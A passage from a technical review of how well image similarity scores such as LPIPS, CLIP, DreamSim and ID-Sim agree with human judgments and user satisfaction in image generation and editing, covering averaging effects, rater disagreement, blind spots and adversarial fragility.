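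Averages can also hide a difference in the best results. If people took more risks on their last attempt, they might have produced more excellent images and more bad ones, leaving the average unchanged. Counting how often each attempt had the highest *score* would test this. Outsiders could rank the images without knowing their order to test for bias towards the final attempt. The outside raters in the study by Vafa and colleagues preferred the fifth attempt to the first 62% of the time, so some improvement is visible to people who didn't make the images.

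### Retraining LPIPS on people's rankings

*CLPIPS* uses the students' rankings to adjust LPIPS. A ranking of ten images gives 45 pairs, each with one image that the student considered closer to the target. As with DreamSim, the training loss for a pair falls to zero only when that image has the smaller distance by a set margin, here 0.03. Training adjusts only the weights LPIPS uses to combine the underlying network's features and leaves the network itself unchanged. Training so few weights reduces the risk of overfitting to 20 people's choices.

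The rank correlation with the students' rankings rose from 0.432 to 0.524, and the ICC from 0.60 to 0.68. If the rankings behave like those of normally distributed data, the score and the student ordered about 68% of pairs the same way, up from 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a real gain for such a small change, but the retrained score would still often rank something other than the student's favourite first.

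Agreement also varies a lot from one target to another. *CLPIPS* shows one set of ten images for which LPIPS had an ICC of −1.41, equivalent to a rank correlation of about −0.41, so LPIPS tended to reverse the student's ranking. The retrained score reached about 0.29 on that set. The paper uses the set to illustrate the improvement, so it probably isn't typical.

It is unclear how much of the overall gain would carry over to new images. The researchers trained on 70% of the target sets and held out the rest, but the confidence intervals for the final figures are too narrow to come from the held-out sets alone, so those figures probably include images used in training. Resampling the target sets gave an average ICC gain of 0.084 (interval 0.071 to 0.10). This shows that a few unusual targets did not produce the gain, but it does not show that the gain would appear with different people or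 pictures. The researchers say they did not directly test whether the new weights transfer to unseen images.

### Agreement on averages for whole systems

Similarity scores seem to agree with human ratings much more closely when researchers compare averages. Vafa and colleagues ranked their ten models by average human similarity rating, DreamSim score and CLIP score, and found the rankings "relatively aligned". Each average covers about 277 attempts but only about 55 targets.

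*What Comes Next?*, which evaluates illustrated story continuations, reports a stronger result. Across the 32 system configurations in its Omni-StoryBench benchmark, the images' average DreamSim distance from the actual next page had a correlation of −0.91 with their average score from judges. The correlation is negative because a smaller distance means a closer match.

The judges in that comparison are three vision-language models, not people. They score each image from 1 to 10 on four criteria, only one of which is consistency with the actual page. The others are agreement with the book's general description, continuity with the current page, and whether the image meets the conditions set for the next page. They are also instructed not to require the same composition as the original.

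In a separate study in the same paper, which compares the judges with people, 24 annotators rated outputs from all 32 configurations on ten of the benchmark's 900 story transitions, using the same four criteria. Across configurations, the average human and judge scores for images had a correlation of 0.93.

The paper doesn't give a correlation between DreamSim and the human scores, but the other two figures restrict what it can be. If two quantities have correlations of strength $a$ and $b$ with a third, the strength of their correlation with each other must lie between

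$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a=0.91$ and $b=0.93$, the range is about 0.69 to 1, so average DreamSim distance must have agreed fairly well with average human scores in this study.

The configurations made this an easy test, because they ranged from pipelines with a strong planning model and a modern image generator to much weaker systems that use one model for text, images and speech. Each configuration's human average comes from only about five image ratings, so a correlation of 0.93 would be very unlikely if the systems were similar in quality. Some configurations differ only in the speech component, so the 32 configurations are not all independent tests of an image score. The paper treats its human study as support for broad comparisons between systems rather than exact rankings.

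### Why averages agree better than single images

A score can agree poorly with people about single images but well about models because averaging over images reduces random errors. Suppose models differ in how close their images typically come to the target, and this typical closeness has variance $V$ across models. An image's computed score and a person's rating of it are on the same scale, and each equals the model's typical closeness plus its own random noise with variance $E$.

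Averaging over $n$ images reduces the noise variance to $E/n$ and leaves the differences between models unchanged. The average score and the average rating then each have variance $V+E/n$. Their covariance is $V$, because the models' typical closeness is all that they share. The correlation between them is therefore

$$r=\frac{V}{V+E/n}.$$

The table shows what happens when $E$ is 9, for models that differ a lot and for models that are more alike.

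| Images averaged per model | Correlation if $V=1$ | Correlation if $V=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With $V=1$, a score that is nearly useless for single images ranks models very well when averaged over 100 images. A high correlation between averages is therefore little evidence that the score can choose the best of one user's attempts or separate two good models. If the variance between models is a tenth as large, reaching the same correlation takes ten times as many images.

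$n$ should count independent images. The scores for five attempts by one person at one target are likely to share errors, for instance because CLIP overrates any image with that target's background. Averaging over the 277 attempts per model in Vafa and colleagues' study therefore reduces noise less than averaging over 277 attempts at different targets would.

The formula is also too pessimistic because it treats all variation within a model as noise. One person's attempts with the same model differ in how close they come to the target, and LPIPS detects some of this variation, as its rank correlation of 0.43 shows. But the large differences between strong and weak models, which make it easier to compare systems by score, don't help rank those attempts.

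Scores from the vision-language models that judge images in Omni-StoryBench also agree more closely when averaged by configuration than on individual images. The rank correlation between any two models is 0.80 to 0.86 on individual images and 0.97 to 0.98 on the configuration averages.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging helps only with errors that differ from image to image. Suppose that CLIP consistently overrates the glossy style of one model and underrates the grainy style of another. Every image from the first model then gets a small undeserved bonus, and so does its average. If such biases have variance $B$ between models and people don't share them, the correlation with human averages approaches

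$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+B}}$$

as the number of images grows. When $B$ is as large as $V$, the limit is 0.71, whether the researchers generate a thousand images or a million.

In Omni-StoryBench, two speech judges, Audio Flamingo Next and Kimi-Audio, had a rank correlation of only 0.11 on individual recordings. If all their disagreement had been random, averaging nearly 900 recordings per configuration should have raised the correlation to about 0.99, but it rose only to 0.40. The two judges evidently differ consistently about which systems speak well.

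A bias that two measures share has the opposite effect and makes their agreement look stronger than it should. If DreamSim and a vision-language model both overrate the glossy style, their averages will rise and fall together partly because of that shared error. This could have strengthened the correlation of −0.91, since both are neural networks trained on large collections of images. The human study makes a large shared bias less likely, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would matter when two systems have similar scores.

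### How much people disagree

Even a perfect score could not match every human judgment, because people disagree. Suppose each person's rating is the general opinion of an image plus individual variation, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of $R$. A score that matched the general opinion exactly would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{R}$ with one person's ratings.

| Correlation between two people ($R$) | Highest correlation between a general score and one person |
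|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

The retrained LPIPS score's correlation of 0.52 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely people agree with each other. It is close to the best any general score could do if two people's rankings of the same attempts would have a correlation of 0.3, but far short of it if they would have a correlation of 0.9. *CLPIPS* mentions that variability in human judgment may impose an upper limit, but its data can't show where that limit is, because only the student who made each set of images ranked it. The players' ratings in Vodrahalli and Zou's game have the same drawback.

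Measured agreement between people varies with the task. In the Omni-StoryBench human study, Krippendorff's alpha for images was between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the criterion. It was 0.46 to 0.72 for text and 0.26 to 0.35 for speech. The image figures suggest that people can agree well about generated pictures, but the annotators were comparing the output of very different systems. One person's ten attempts to generate the same cat are much more alike, so people would probably agree less about how to rank them.

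When Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS on small image patches, it matched people's choices 69.8% of the time, while another person matched them 73.9% of the time. Disagreement between people therefore accounts for most of the score's shortfall from perfect agreement on these patches.

The number of raters also affects the result. Averaging $k$ people's ratings removes some of the individual variation, and the highest possible correlation with that average is

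$$\sqrt{\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}}.$$

If a single rating has reliability $R=0.5$, the maximum expected correlation between a similarity score and the average human rating rises from 0.71 with one rater to 0.91 with five. A study that averages five ratings per image can therefore report a much higher correlation than a study that collects only one, even if both use the same score on the same images.

Averaging over raters makes sense for predicting what people in general would consider similar. It is less helpful for predicting one user's judgment, because some of the variation it removes may be that user's settled view. One student may care mostly about colour and another about the shape of the robot's head, and both may rank consistently. *CLPIPS* presents its score as personalised, but it trains a single set of weights on everyone's rankings, so it can learn only what the students had in common.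 A score fitted to one person could exceed $\sqrt{R}$. Its limit would depend on how consistently that person ranks the same images, which researchers could measure by asking for the ranking again a week later.

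## Differences between images that the scores miss or exaggerate

A researcher can't tell from a rank correlation of about 0.5 which images a score puts in the wrong order. Many of the mistakes come from the way a network represents images, so they recur whenever images differ in the same way. One score may hardly change when a boat turns round, and another may fall sharply when only the beach is different.

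### Different images with nearly the same embedding

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pictures that look different but have almost the same CLIP embedding. A million images form about 500 billion pairs, too many to check by eye, so they used a second network as a reference: DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also learns without captions. They took images from the ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics collections and kept pairs with a CLIP cosine above 0.95 and a DINOv2 cosine below 0.6, which they call "CLIP-blind" pairs.

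The researchers then selected 150 pairs by inspection and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the differences were easy to see. With the same version of CLIP, all 150 pairs would pass the 90% threshold FashionEdit uses to count a user as satisfied.

GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns. Tong and colleagues then tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of images for each pattern. A model received two images and two short descriptions and earned credit only if it matched both correctly. The table gives the results for the original CLIP, for SigLIP, and for DFN, which had the highest average.

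| Pattern | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Position and relation to other things | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
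| Text | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Average | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

Each pair accounts for 6.7 percentage points of a score, so small differences within a row mean little. The averages are more reliable, and they show that size alone doesn't solve the problem. The largest model, with about 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, below a version of SigLIP with fewer than 900 million. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data helped only with colour and state.

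The researchers looked for extreme disagreements between two networks, so their results don't show how often CLIP-blind pairs turn up among ordinary attempts at a target. They would also have missed any difference that neither network detects. The table measures how well models match images to words, so errors there could come from a weak text network. The cosines above 0.95 are better evidence about image similarity because they compare images directly.

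### What newer encoders preserve

Later work suggests that the way an image encoder, the network that produces embeddings, is trained matters more than its age. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares encoders inside vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. CLIP and SigLIP still did less well on tasks that depend on fine spatial relationships. Replacing them with AIMv2, whose training gives feedback on each part of an image, improved the answers to Tong and colleagues' questions.

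Two image embeddings can have a high cosine and still preserve a difference between the images. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) finds that a program can estimate an object's orientation accurately from the features of several encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are still $\sqrt{2-2(0.95)}\approx 0.32$ apart. If part of that gap reflects orientation, a program trained to estimate orientation can use that part and ignore the rest. The cosine combines that part with every other difference, most of which may be small.

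This would help explain why tuning under 1% of the weights improved DreamSim so much. The tuning may mainly have increased the influence of information the networks already contained. However, vision-language models usually take a separate vector for each patch of the image, and orientation may be harder to recover from the single vector that most similarity scores use.

### Mistakes in a small part of the picture

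A whole-image vector has to summarise everything in the picture, so a mistake in one corner may barely affect it. Imagine a network that simply averages the vectors of all the regions in an image. An output matches the target except in one region, which covers a fraction $f$ of the picture. Let $a$ be the vector for the matching part, $b$ the vector for the remaining region in the target, and $c$ the vector for that region in the output. If all three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two images is

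$$\frac{\big((1-f)a+fb\big)\cdot\big((1-f)a+fc\big)}{\|(1-f)a+fb\|\,\|(1-f)a+fc\|}=\frac{(1-f)^2}{(1-f)^2+f^2}.$$

| Share of the picture that is wrong | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 |
| 5% | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.988 |
| 25% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

An output with a quarter of the picture completely wrong would still score 0.90. If the misspelt name on the rowing boat covers a thousandth of the picture, the error lowers the cosine by about a millionth. Real networks don't weight all regions equally, and may give a face more influence than a patch of sand. The table shows why small mistakes tend to have little effect on the score, but it can't predict how much a particular mistake would change a CLIP or DINO score.

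*Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* argues that whole-image DINO and CLIP scores often hide details such as inconsistent lettering on a balloon. Its method aligns two images and maps their differences, and the lettering stands out on the map. The balloon is a single example, chosen to show what the map can do.

In *PromptIQ*, Chhetri and Sainju (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate cars, buses, trucks and bicycles, first from very short prompts such as "car" and then from longer ones written by ChatGPT. The short prompts often produced vehicles with missing or distorted parts, while the longer ones produced well-formed vehicles. CLIP scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.30 for the short prompts and from 0.21 to 0.27 for the longer ones, so the worse set of images scored slightly higher, if anything.

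Their own score splits a vehicle into segments, uses another model to caption each one, and compares the captions with a list of expected parts, such as wheels, doors and mirrors. Flawed vehicles scored as low as 0.16 and well-formed ones as high as 0.54.

This is weak evidence about similarity to a target, because the CLIP scores compare an image with a prompt, and an image of a car with a missing door still shows a car. Chhetri and Sainju tested only four kinds of vehicle and didn't ask people to rate the images. Their score also keeps only the best match between any segment and any expected part, so a car with one convincing wheel and no doors could score as well as a complete car. A malformed hand is a similar case in principle, although *PromptIQ* includes no test of hands. The hand might fill 2% of a portrait, which in the averaging example would lower the cosine by only 0.0004.

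Newer encoders can also fail when part of an object is changed. *NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each score separated the true object from a version with one part altered. By the paper's strict measure, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 all succeeded 0% of the time. Guessing should occasionally succeed, so the scores must have consistently rated the altered objects as more similar, presumably because those objects kept their original pose and surroundings while the true match appeared in a new view.

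Faces take up little of many pictures, but people are very good at noticing when a face belongs to someone else. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) reports that scores such as LPIPS and DISTS only partly track whether face-recognition software can still identify a person. Compression methods tuned to produce attractive images can change who the person appears to be. The paper therefore relies mainly on the cosine similarity between embeddings from ArcFace, a network trained to recognise faces.

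According to *Meta-LoRA* (2025), a matching pose or gaze can raise specialised face scores, and researchers often make this worse by using the same photograph to generate an image and to score it. The paper instead compares the generated image with other photographs of the same person in different poses.

### ID-Sim: a score for the identity of an object

In *ID-Sim*, Chae, Kolkin and colleagues (2026) set out to make a general score that responds to changes in an object but not in its surroundings. They treat two objects as the same if their shape, texture and colour are visually indistinguishable. By this definition, two identical screwdrivers from one factory are the same object, but repainting a chair makes it a different one.

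ID-Sim's training set has 10,000 triplets, each with two pictures of one object and one of a different object. About a third of the triplets contain only real photographs. In another third, an image editor placed the same object in new surroundings or lighting, and in the rest it altered the object itself. ID-Sim starts from DINOv3 and adds a small number of trainable weights. Part of the training compares image patches as an unordered collection, matching each to its likely counterparts, so the object doesn't have to be in the same place in both pictures.

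For one test, the researchers recruited people to judge whether 2,000 pairs of pictures, including generated images, showed the same object. They excluded anyone who missed a check question and collected three to nine judgments per pair. The table uses the full results for *ID-Sim* and gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen "same" pair above a randomly chosen "different" pair.

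| Score | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| LPIPS | 48.3% |
| CLIP | 59.4% |
| DreamSim | 60.3% |
| DINOv3 | 64.2% |
| ID-Sim | 70.5% |

LPIPS did no better than guessing, and CLIP and DreamSim did only moderately better. The test is harsher than it looks, because a pair counted as "same" only if about 80% of the annotators agreed. Most annotators had called more than 200 of the "different" pairs the same, so some of the apparent errors are close calls.

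DreamBench++ is an older set of human ratings of how well generated images preserve a subject. DreamSim matched these ratings slightly better than ID-Sim did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.69. Chae and colleagues reasonably argue that the ratings are noisy because each image has only two ratings, but noise alone would tend to lower both correlations and doesn't explain why DreamSim came first. The raters may also have considered pose or overall appearance.

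A further experiment separates the kinds of change. The researchers took 100 objects and varied each one's identity together with its background, viewpoint or lighting. For every score, they fitted

$$\text{similarity}=\beta_0+\beta_1(\text{change in context})+\beta_2(\text{change in identity})$$

and used $-\beta_1$ and $-\beta_2$ as its sensitivity to each change. CLIP, OpenCLIP and LPIPS responded least to identity. DreamSim responded moderately to identity, but about as much to background and lighting. DINOv3 tolerated new viewpoints and lighting better than new backgrounds. ID-Sim combined the strongest response to identity with a weak response to context.

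ID-Sim had an advantage in this experiment because Qwen-Image-Edit, the image editor used here, also supplied the new backgrounds and lighting for its training. It is also unclear how a unit of change in a background compares with one in an object, so comparing how different scores respond to the same kind of change is safer than comparing how one score responds to different kinds.

ID-Sim may discount differences that matter to someone reproducing a whole target image, including its background. It also can't determine which of several objects in a picture matters unless someone marks the region to compare.

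### Changes that people may overlook

The opposite error is a large drop in score caused by something the user would disregard. Cvejic and colleagues' main test shows how strongly a background can affect the result. Each case includes a reference picture of an object, pictures of the same object in other settings, and pictures in which an image model has painted similar but different objects into the reference background. A good identity score should score the same object higher. By the strict measure, CLIP succeeded in 10.3% of cases, DINOv2 in 20.4% and SigLIP 2 in 30.7%.

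The researchers then trained a small extra component for SigLIP 2 on lookalikes of this kind. This raised its success rate to 99.2%, but its correlation with human ratings on DreamBench++ rose only from 0.516 to 0.545. Ordinary attempts to draw a subject probably seldom require choosing between the right object in the wrong place and a different object in the right one. A score can therefore do badly on this test and still agree with people almost as well on ordinary images.

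Bartkowiak, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *MaSC*, separate the subject from the background before comparing images. They argue that CLIP and DINO scores agree poorly with people's judgments because they lack this step. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) replaces the similarity score with a search task. For example, it tests whether a search using a generated picture of a pet ranks photographs of that pet highly.

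Viewpoint can affect similarity scores as much as background does. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) includes a test of whether two photographs show the same individual animal. The researchers wanted to make it difficult by using pairs with low DINOv2 similarity, but almost all of these would have shown an animal's left side in one photograph and its right side in the other. To test anything besides viewpoint, they had to compare only photographs taken from similar viewpoints.

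Scores that compare corresponding positions are also highly sensitive to geometric changes. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) presents a method for detecting when a system has copied a training image, and tests it on copies that were cropped, flipped, partly covered or rotated. Rotating a copy by 30 degrees reduced SSIM to 0.207 and increased the LPIPS distance. The paper's own score, which combines patch features, CLIP features and texture, stayed between 0.748 and 0.970 across these changes.

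The low SSIM score is a mistake when the goal is to detect copies, because the tilted image is still a copy. But a user trying to reproduce a seascape would probably object to a horizon tilted by 30 degrees, so the new method's high score could overstate that user's satisfaction.

### Changes too small to see

Learned scores can also change when the picture looks the same. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used optimisation to find tiny changes to the reference images in NIGHTS that would mislead a score. They limited the total size of each change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a total of 0.5 spread evenly would alter each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

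The table shows how often each score still agreed with people. The CLIP and DINO versions here had also been tuned on NIGHTS, which is why CLIP starts so high.

| Score | No change | Total change of 0.5 | Total change of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 1.2% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 19.3% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 72.2% |

In a separate test, the researchers altered 500 photographs to move their embeddings as far as possible. The altered copies looked the same as the originals, but the DreamSim distance between each pair averaged about 0.6. The distance between identical images is 0.

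These are worst cases that a program has to search for. A person trying different prompts is very unlikely to produce one by accident, so they are weak evidence of how large everyday errors are. They matter more when a system adjusts its images to raise a score.

LipSim limits the problem mathematically. Its network can't move two embeddings further apart than the images themselves are, which guarantees that

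$$|d(x+\delta,x')-d(x,x')|\le\|\delta\|,$$

where $\delta$ is the change to image $x$ and $x'$ is the image that the score compares it with. A tiny change can therefore have only a tiny effect on the distance. The cost is visible in the first column of the table, where LipSim agrees with people about 10 percentage points less often than DreamSim.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that avoided this drawback. During training, a program repeatedly searches for the small change to an image that would shift its embedding the most, and the network learns to keep the embedding close to its original value. One version of CLIP then agreed with people on 91.1% of the NIGHTS triplets, up from 85.1%, without any tuning on human judgments. When the researchers attacked it with changes of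 up to four brightness levels per value, it still agreed with people on 71.8%, compared with 0% for the original.

The higher ordinary agreement is the more interesting result for measuring satisfaction, because it suggests that some of CLIP's disagreement with people came from its response to details they can't see. The resistance to attack is an experimental result rather than a guarantee like LipSim's, so a stronger attack might overcome it.

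### When the targets, images and scores depend on similar networks

An error is especially hard to detect if it affects both the images and the score. Networks from the CLIP family were involved at every stage of the game that Vodrahalli and Zou ran with AI-generated targets:

1. The researchers generated ten candidate targets from a prompt and kept the one with the lowest median CLIP distance to 50 other images from the same prompt.
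2. They also used CLIP distance to choose the seed for the players' images.
3. Stable Diffusion 2.1 processed each player's prompt with the text network from OpenCLIP.
4. The game computed the score from CLIP distance, and rescaled it so that the original prompt with the chosen seed would score 100.

Suppose CLIP embeddings hardly reflect which way a boat faces. The chosen seed might then produce a boat facing the wrong way, and that image would set the standard for a perfect score. Typing "facing left" might have little effect if the text network also represents direction poorly. The score would hardly reveal the mistake, so the game could appear to be going well.

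There is some evidence that text networks have such weaknesses. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) collected about 2.1 million pairs of captions, all from one dataset, that CLIP encodes similarly even though they describe different images. That is only about one in 90,000 possible pairs, but Tong and colleagues cite this work as showing that failures in a text encoder carry over to the image generators that use it. OpenCLIP and CLIP are separate networks with different training data, so their errors probably overlap only partly.

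Two similarity scores can give similar results and still miss or exaggerate the same differences between images. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports that, in its experiment with target images, DreamSim gave much the same results as CLIP. This is somewhat reassuring, but two of DreamSim's three networks are CLIP and OpenCLIP, so an error those networks share could affect both sets of results.

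Vodrahalli and Zou reply that players' own ratings led to mostly similar conclusions about steerability. The figure recalculated from those ratings stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the original in all but two cases. The exceptions were science fiction and space images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, where people's ratings of their own results were harsher than the score, and nature images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. AI-generated images still appeared harder to reproduce than real ones.

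This supports using CLIP for broad comparisons between types of image. The evidence is weaker for individual categories, since the paid version of the game had only eight science fiction and space targets and nine nature targets. With so few targets, the confidence intervals are likely to be wide and could include a fairly large difference.

The human ratings can't test the first two stages, because the players rated images made with targets and seeds that the researchers had already selected using CLIP. The players had probably also seen the scores. A more independent check would draw the targets and seeds at random and recruit judges who have never seen the scores.

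## When a closer match does not satisfy the user

Even if a score ranked images by similarity to the target exactly as the user would, using it to measure satisfaction would still require the first two assumptions behind the ideal-point reward: the user has a single target, and every step away from it makes the user less satisfied. Neither assumption holds in general, and both fail badly when the system itself receives the image that evaluators compare with its output.

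### One request, many good images

Someone who edits a village newsletter asks for a lighthouse at dusk. Thousands of different pictures would do. If $G$ is the set of images that would satisfy the editor completely, a more realistic version of the reward is

$$r(x) = -\min_{g\in G} d(g,x),$$

which depends on the distance from the output to the *nearest* acceptable image. An evaluator who picks one member of $G$ as the target $x_g$ computes $-d(x_g,x)$ instead. This can never be higher than the editor's own reward, and it can be much lower. If the evaluator's target is a striped lighthouse and the system draws a white one that the editor likes just as much, the score falls and the editor loses nothing.

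This error matters more because it affects systems unequally. A system whose usual style happens to resemble the chosen targets will be marked down less than one that draws equally good pictures in another style.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes a study in which people ranked images by personal taste. GPT-4o expanded short, abstract prompts into four specific versions each, which differed in style and content, and SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, generated an image from each version. Each person ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four images. Different people often ranked the same set differently, so an evaluator who treated any one image as the correct picture for the prompt would misjudge what some people preferred. The researchers had removed sets on which they expected little disagreement, so the data can't show how common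 disagreement is. The rankings also don't show how many of the four images a person would have accepted.

Even people with a definite idea may change it when they see the results. Wen and colleagues found that showing people alternatives helped them discover preferences they hadn't been able to express. Suppose the newsletter editor begins with a clear evening in mind, sees one output with fog, and decides that fog is better. Each later image has more fog and pleases the editor more, but its similarity score falls because it is less like the original target.

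The evaluator could wait until the editor has chosen a final image and use that image as the target. The final output would then match perfectly by definition, even if the editor chose it only because time had run out.

### Details that matter more to the user than to the eye

People can agree about how alike two images look and still disagree about which differences matter. Let $\delta_k$ be the size of the difference between output and target in some respect $k$, such as lettering or background. Perceived distance and dissatisfaction might each be a weighted sum of these differences:

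$$d=\sum_k v_k\,\delta_k,\qquad \text{dissatisfaction}=\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k .$$

The two sums rank every possible pair of outputs the same way only if the weights $w_k$ are proportional to the weights $v_k$. For the woman who wants her father's boat on a card, two swapped letters have a tiny $v_k$ and a large $w_k$. She can consistently say that the picture with "Matra" on the bow looks more like what she imagined and still choose the other one. Fitting a similarity score to her judgments of likeness wouldn't help, because the fitted weights would approximate $v_k$, not $w_k$.

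The weights $w_k$ also differ between people. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two images of a snow-covered mountain range and a wooden dock. Two users rate both images on several criteria but prioritize different ones, so they prefer different images.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on user satisfaction. A default image is one of a small stock of similar pictures that Midjourney produces for many unrelated prompts, apparently because it doesn't recognise the words. Forty-eight people each saw four images, each with its supposed prompt, and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. The researchers had generated two of the images after replacing part of the prompt with a nonsense word, but showed participants the original wording.

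| What participants saw | Average satisfaction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Image from the exact prompt | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| "Raven" replaced, subtle change in the image | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| "Leaves and flowers" replaced, noticeable change | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Default image | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Midjourney received each of the two altered prompts with one phrase missing. The first full prompt asked for a woman with a black raven on her head, and the resulting picture looked almost as if a raven could be there. The mismatch in the second picture was easier to see. The odds that a participant was satisfied rather than dissatisfied were about 11 times as high for the first picture as for the second, although a count of missing phrases would rate the two as equally bad.

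The image without a proper raven scored 0.3 higher than the one from the exact prompt, though with 48 people that difference could easily be due to chance. The exact prompt's score of 4.6 is perhaps more informative, since it is not far above the middle of the scale.

This is modest evidence for unequal weights. Each condition had a single image, so people may have been responding to the subject or the style. The experiment had no target image or similarity score, and participants hadn't written the prompts. The gap between 4.9 and 2.6 also fits the second assumption fairly well, since a more noticeable difference is presumably a larger perceived distance. The result counts against treating all omissions alike, and less clearly against perceived similarity itself.

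Lee and colleagues used SSIM, DINO and CLIP to measure how closely candidate images resembled images from a user's history, then compared the scores with the user's actual choices. All three scores correlated only weakly with those choices. Their own model, PIGReward, which infers a user's criteria from earlier choices, did better.

However, a person who chose an image of a misty forest last week doesn't necessarily want today's image of a castle to look like it. The result is a good reason not to use past favourites as targets, but it is weaker evidence about users who have a particular picture in mind.

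### A near copy with one ugly flaw

A café owner wants a picture of a hand holding a cup and has a target image. One output matches it almost perfectly, except that the hand has six fingers. Another shows a different cup from a lower angle, and everything in it is well drawn. Suppose the owner's satisfaction, out of 10, is

$$S = 10 - 10d - p,$$

where $d$ is the perceived distance from the target and $p$ is a penalty for flaws that would bother the owner in any picture. All the numbers in this table are invented.

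| Output | Distance $d$ | Flaw penalty $p$ | Satisfaction if only distance counted | Satisfaction $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy with six fingers | 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Well-made variant | 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The near copy with the six-fingered hand has a 3-point advantage in distance, so any penalty above 3 for the extra finger reverses the order. The owner would choose the other picture, even though a perfect similarity score would be higher for the near copy.

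The extra finger is a difference from the target, so a perfect measure of similarity already includes it, as a small part of the 0.1. A researcher could increase $d$ until the order was right, but $d$ would then measure how much the owner dislikes the picture. Someone asked only how alike the two images look would have no reason to give the same answer.

This problem is worse because the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$, as is also true of cosine similarity, LPIPS and DreamSim. If the *target* had six fingers and the output had five, the distance would still be 0.1, although the owner would call the change an improvement. In the experiments with AI-generated targets, a participant whose picture corrected a badly drawn hand would have lost a little similarity.

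### Editors that return the input unchanged

In the experiments where people try to reproduce an image, the system never receives that image. In other tasks, the system receives a reference image and is scored on how closely its output resembles it, so the easiest way to get a high score is to return the reference image unchanged.

Image editing is the clearest case. The user supplies a picture and an instruction, such as "let the horse wear a hat". As *Instruction-based Image Editing* explains, the editor has to make the requested change and preserve everything else, so researchers usually measure the two separately. They measure preservation by the similarity between the output and the original picture. *EditVal* (2023) finds that DINO similarity correlates strongly with human ratings of preservation for almost every type of edit. But an editor that returns the picture unchanged gets a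 perfect preservation score, with a cosine of exactly 1 and an LPIPS distance of 0, even though it has not made the requested change.

An image-editing method can score high on similarity by leaving the original picture almost unchanged. In a comparison in *TiNO-Edit* (2024), the method with the highest DINO similarity to the original pictures hardly changed them and matched the prompt worst.

One possible solution is to compare the output with a correctly edited picture, so that the unedited input is no longer the right answer. Krojer, Vattikonda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations*, using MagicBrush, a dataset of correct edits that people made with DALL-E 2. They compared two trained editors with a rule that copies the input. L1 in the table is the average absolute difference between pixels, so lower values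 mean a closer match.

| Output compared with the correct edit | L1 distance | DINO similarity | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.112 | 0.746 | 0.854 |
| Editor trained on MagicBrush | 0.072 | 0.865 | 0.915 |
| Unedited input | 0.036 | 0.917 | 0.943 |

The copy came first on every measure, even against an editor trained on the same kind of data.

The reason is easy to see with L1. Suppose the edit covers a fraction $f$ of the picture, and within that area the original differs from the correct edit by an average of $e$ per pixel. The copy is wrong only there, so its distance is $fe$. An editor makes the change with some remaining error $a$ and also alters the rest of the picture slightly, by an average of $b$. Its distance is $fa+(1-f)b$, and the copy wins whenever

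$$b > \frac{f\,(e-a)}{1-f}.$$

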